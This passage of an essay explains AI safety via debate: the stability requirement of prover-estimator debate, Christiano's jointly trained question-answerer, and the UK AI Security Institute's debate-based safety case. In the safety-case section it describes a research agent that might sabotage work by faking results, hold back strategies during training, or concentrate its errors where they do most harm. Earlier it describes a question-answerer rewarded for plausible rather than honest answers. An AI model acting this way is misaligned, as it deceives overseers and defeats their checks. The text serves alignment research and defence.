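Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies are favourable, so at least ten of those 40 must be flawed to remove the majority. If a random ten are flawed, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, but the majority is certain to disappear. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to fail as each study, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that fails if any step does, ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% chance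 of error in each step is then enough to make the conclusion worthless, since exactly one step could always be wrong.

The protocol rejects a true claim if every way of arguing for it is unstable, because it is designed to avoid accepting false claims. This is a reasonable choice for safety, but it excludes many long proofs and detailed plans unless someone finds a more robust argument for them. Even a stable argument may provide a weak training signal. With ρ equal to 4 and a debate five levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only 1/4^6, or 1/4,096. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct an error in its main theorem.

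In the medical example, the new protocol helps Bob more than Alice. If Alice argues that a sick patient is healthy, Bob can give her claims a low probability because the scan looks wrong to him, without having to explain why. If Alice has the correct hunch, she still has to break it into claims that end in something a person can judge. If that person can't recognise the disease, Bob learns to predict the person's mistake.

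### Training a model to report what it knows

In 2019, Christiano proposed drawing out such knowledge more directly by training an agent and a question-answerer together. The agent learns its task while the question-answerer learns to answer questions about it, and each training update changes both. At every stage, the question-answerer should know everything the agent knows. Christiano thought a question-answerer added afterwards would work less well because it couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned from its main task. It would then be less capable than the agent and couldn't reliably warn people about the agent's plans.

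Kokotajlo asked whether this approach would be competitive. He doubted that AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, would have played as well if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano replied that this was an empirical question, but that the approach would probably be competitive if developers did it carefully. Another participant suggested that the extra burden might be small if the questions were about the game, such as why it had sent a certain unit into battle, since the answers would draw on what it had already learned.

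Getting the question-answerer to report its knowledge is a harder problem. If a model recommends a plan because of the plan's expected consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to report those consequences. But developers who don't know the right answer can reward only what seems right to them. A question-answerer that learns to give plausible answers will score at least as well as an honest one, and better when the truth is surprising. Giving the question-answerer access to all the agent's knowledge doesn't change this incentive.

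Irving separates this from the problem of explaining a complicated reason. On AXRP, he imagined a model that bases its answer on 100 terabytes of data. Developers might stop the model from deceiving people in simple ways but still be unable to show anyone, in a reasonable time, why the answer is right. He thought both problems need solutions and saw his own work as mainly about explanation. In the 2019 interview, he had suggested that debaters might one day point to evidence inside each other's networks, so that one could show that the other believed one thing and said another.

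For the diagnosis, an honest report may be more useful than an explanation. If the hospital could be confident that the question-answerer reports what the model believes, "this patient probably has the disease" would be valuable even without a reason, because the hospital knows how often the model is right. That confidence is hard to get because the hospital can check reports against biopsies only for scans with known outcomes. It has to assume that the reports are also honest on questions that nobody can check.

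### The UK safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

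The argument has four main claims, which depend to different degrees on what the judge can check:

| Claim | Role of the judge's evidence |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | Little direct role |
| An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases | Essential |
| The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent | Indirect, because training continues with the same kind of judge |
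| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Partial, because debates also check the finished papers |

The first claim is difficult for other reasons. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They add that a model may struggle to convert rules of thumb into deductive arguments, which could make it slow to learn to debate well.

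The second claim depends most on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a process that would use enormous resources to explore every possible argument and counter-argument and consult a judge on each. Debate is supposed to produce nearly the same answers with a fraction of the resources, and those answers are supposed to be mostly true. They list several ways this could fail. Some truths may be knowable only from many examples, as with the scans. Judges may have systematic biases, which more training won't average out. A debater could also use one word in two senses, like the container that is aluminium in one claim and steel in another, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this.

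In most of the training, a model that has learned to imitate the human judges takes their place. The developer therefore has to show that people judge well and that the model imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people on mathematics, where the right answers are known, but acknowledge that good results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

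The fourth claim relies mainly on limiting what the agent can do. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 0.5% of them are bad, and serious sabotage needs 50 bad actions (these numbers are invented). The agent would take about five bad actions, far too few for serious sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent places its errors where they do the most damage, so the judge doesn't need to know which actions were bad for this part of the argument. But the company has to know the error rate, and that estimate comes from the second and third claims.

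Buhl and colleagues say that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. Their choice of subject makes the argument easier, because they exclude questions that involve value judgements, which are one of Irving's main reasons for debating in natural language. AI experiments also mostly run on computers, so the judge can ask for a rerun, which is usually quicker than waiting for a biopsy.

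### What debate needs from language

Debate doesn't require language-only training, as Christiano suspected when he questioned Hubinger's bet. The theorems treat each debater as a strategy, however it was produced, so they also hold for a debater that learned from scans. Training only on text also wouldn't guarantee that a model can explain what it knows. A text-trained model might recognise that the same person wrote two anonymous letters but, like Alice, be unable to explain how it could tell.

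A debate's judge needs language to follow the argument but doesn't have to rely on language alone, because the argument can end in a picture, a measurement or a test result. Irving describes a debate as a tree whose leaves are facts that someone can check, and points out that the facts everybody already knows are of limited use. That limit was one reason he worked on GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations from documents. In earlier work on summaries, he had expected a judge to need only the original article, but good summaries explained jargon and converted currencies, so the judge had to look things up elsewhere.

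A judge who reads only text can settle disputes that come down to a calculation or a quotation from a trusted source. But if the dispute is about whether tissue in a medical scan is coarse, the judge needs the scan itself or a reliable measurement of it, and if it is about whether the tissue is a tumour, the judge needs a biopsy. Somebody has to supply this evidence both during training and afterwards. A model that imitates human judges can predict what a person would conclude from a transcript, but it can't supply the result of a biopsy that nobody has done.
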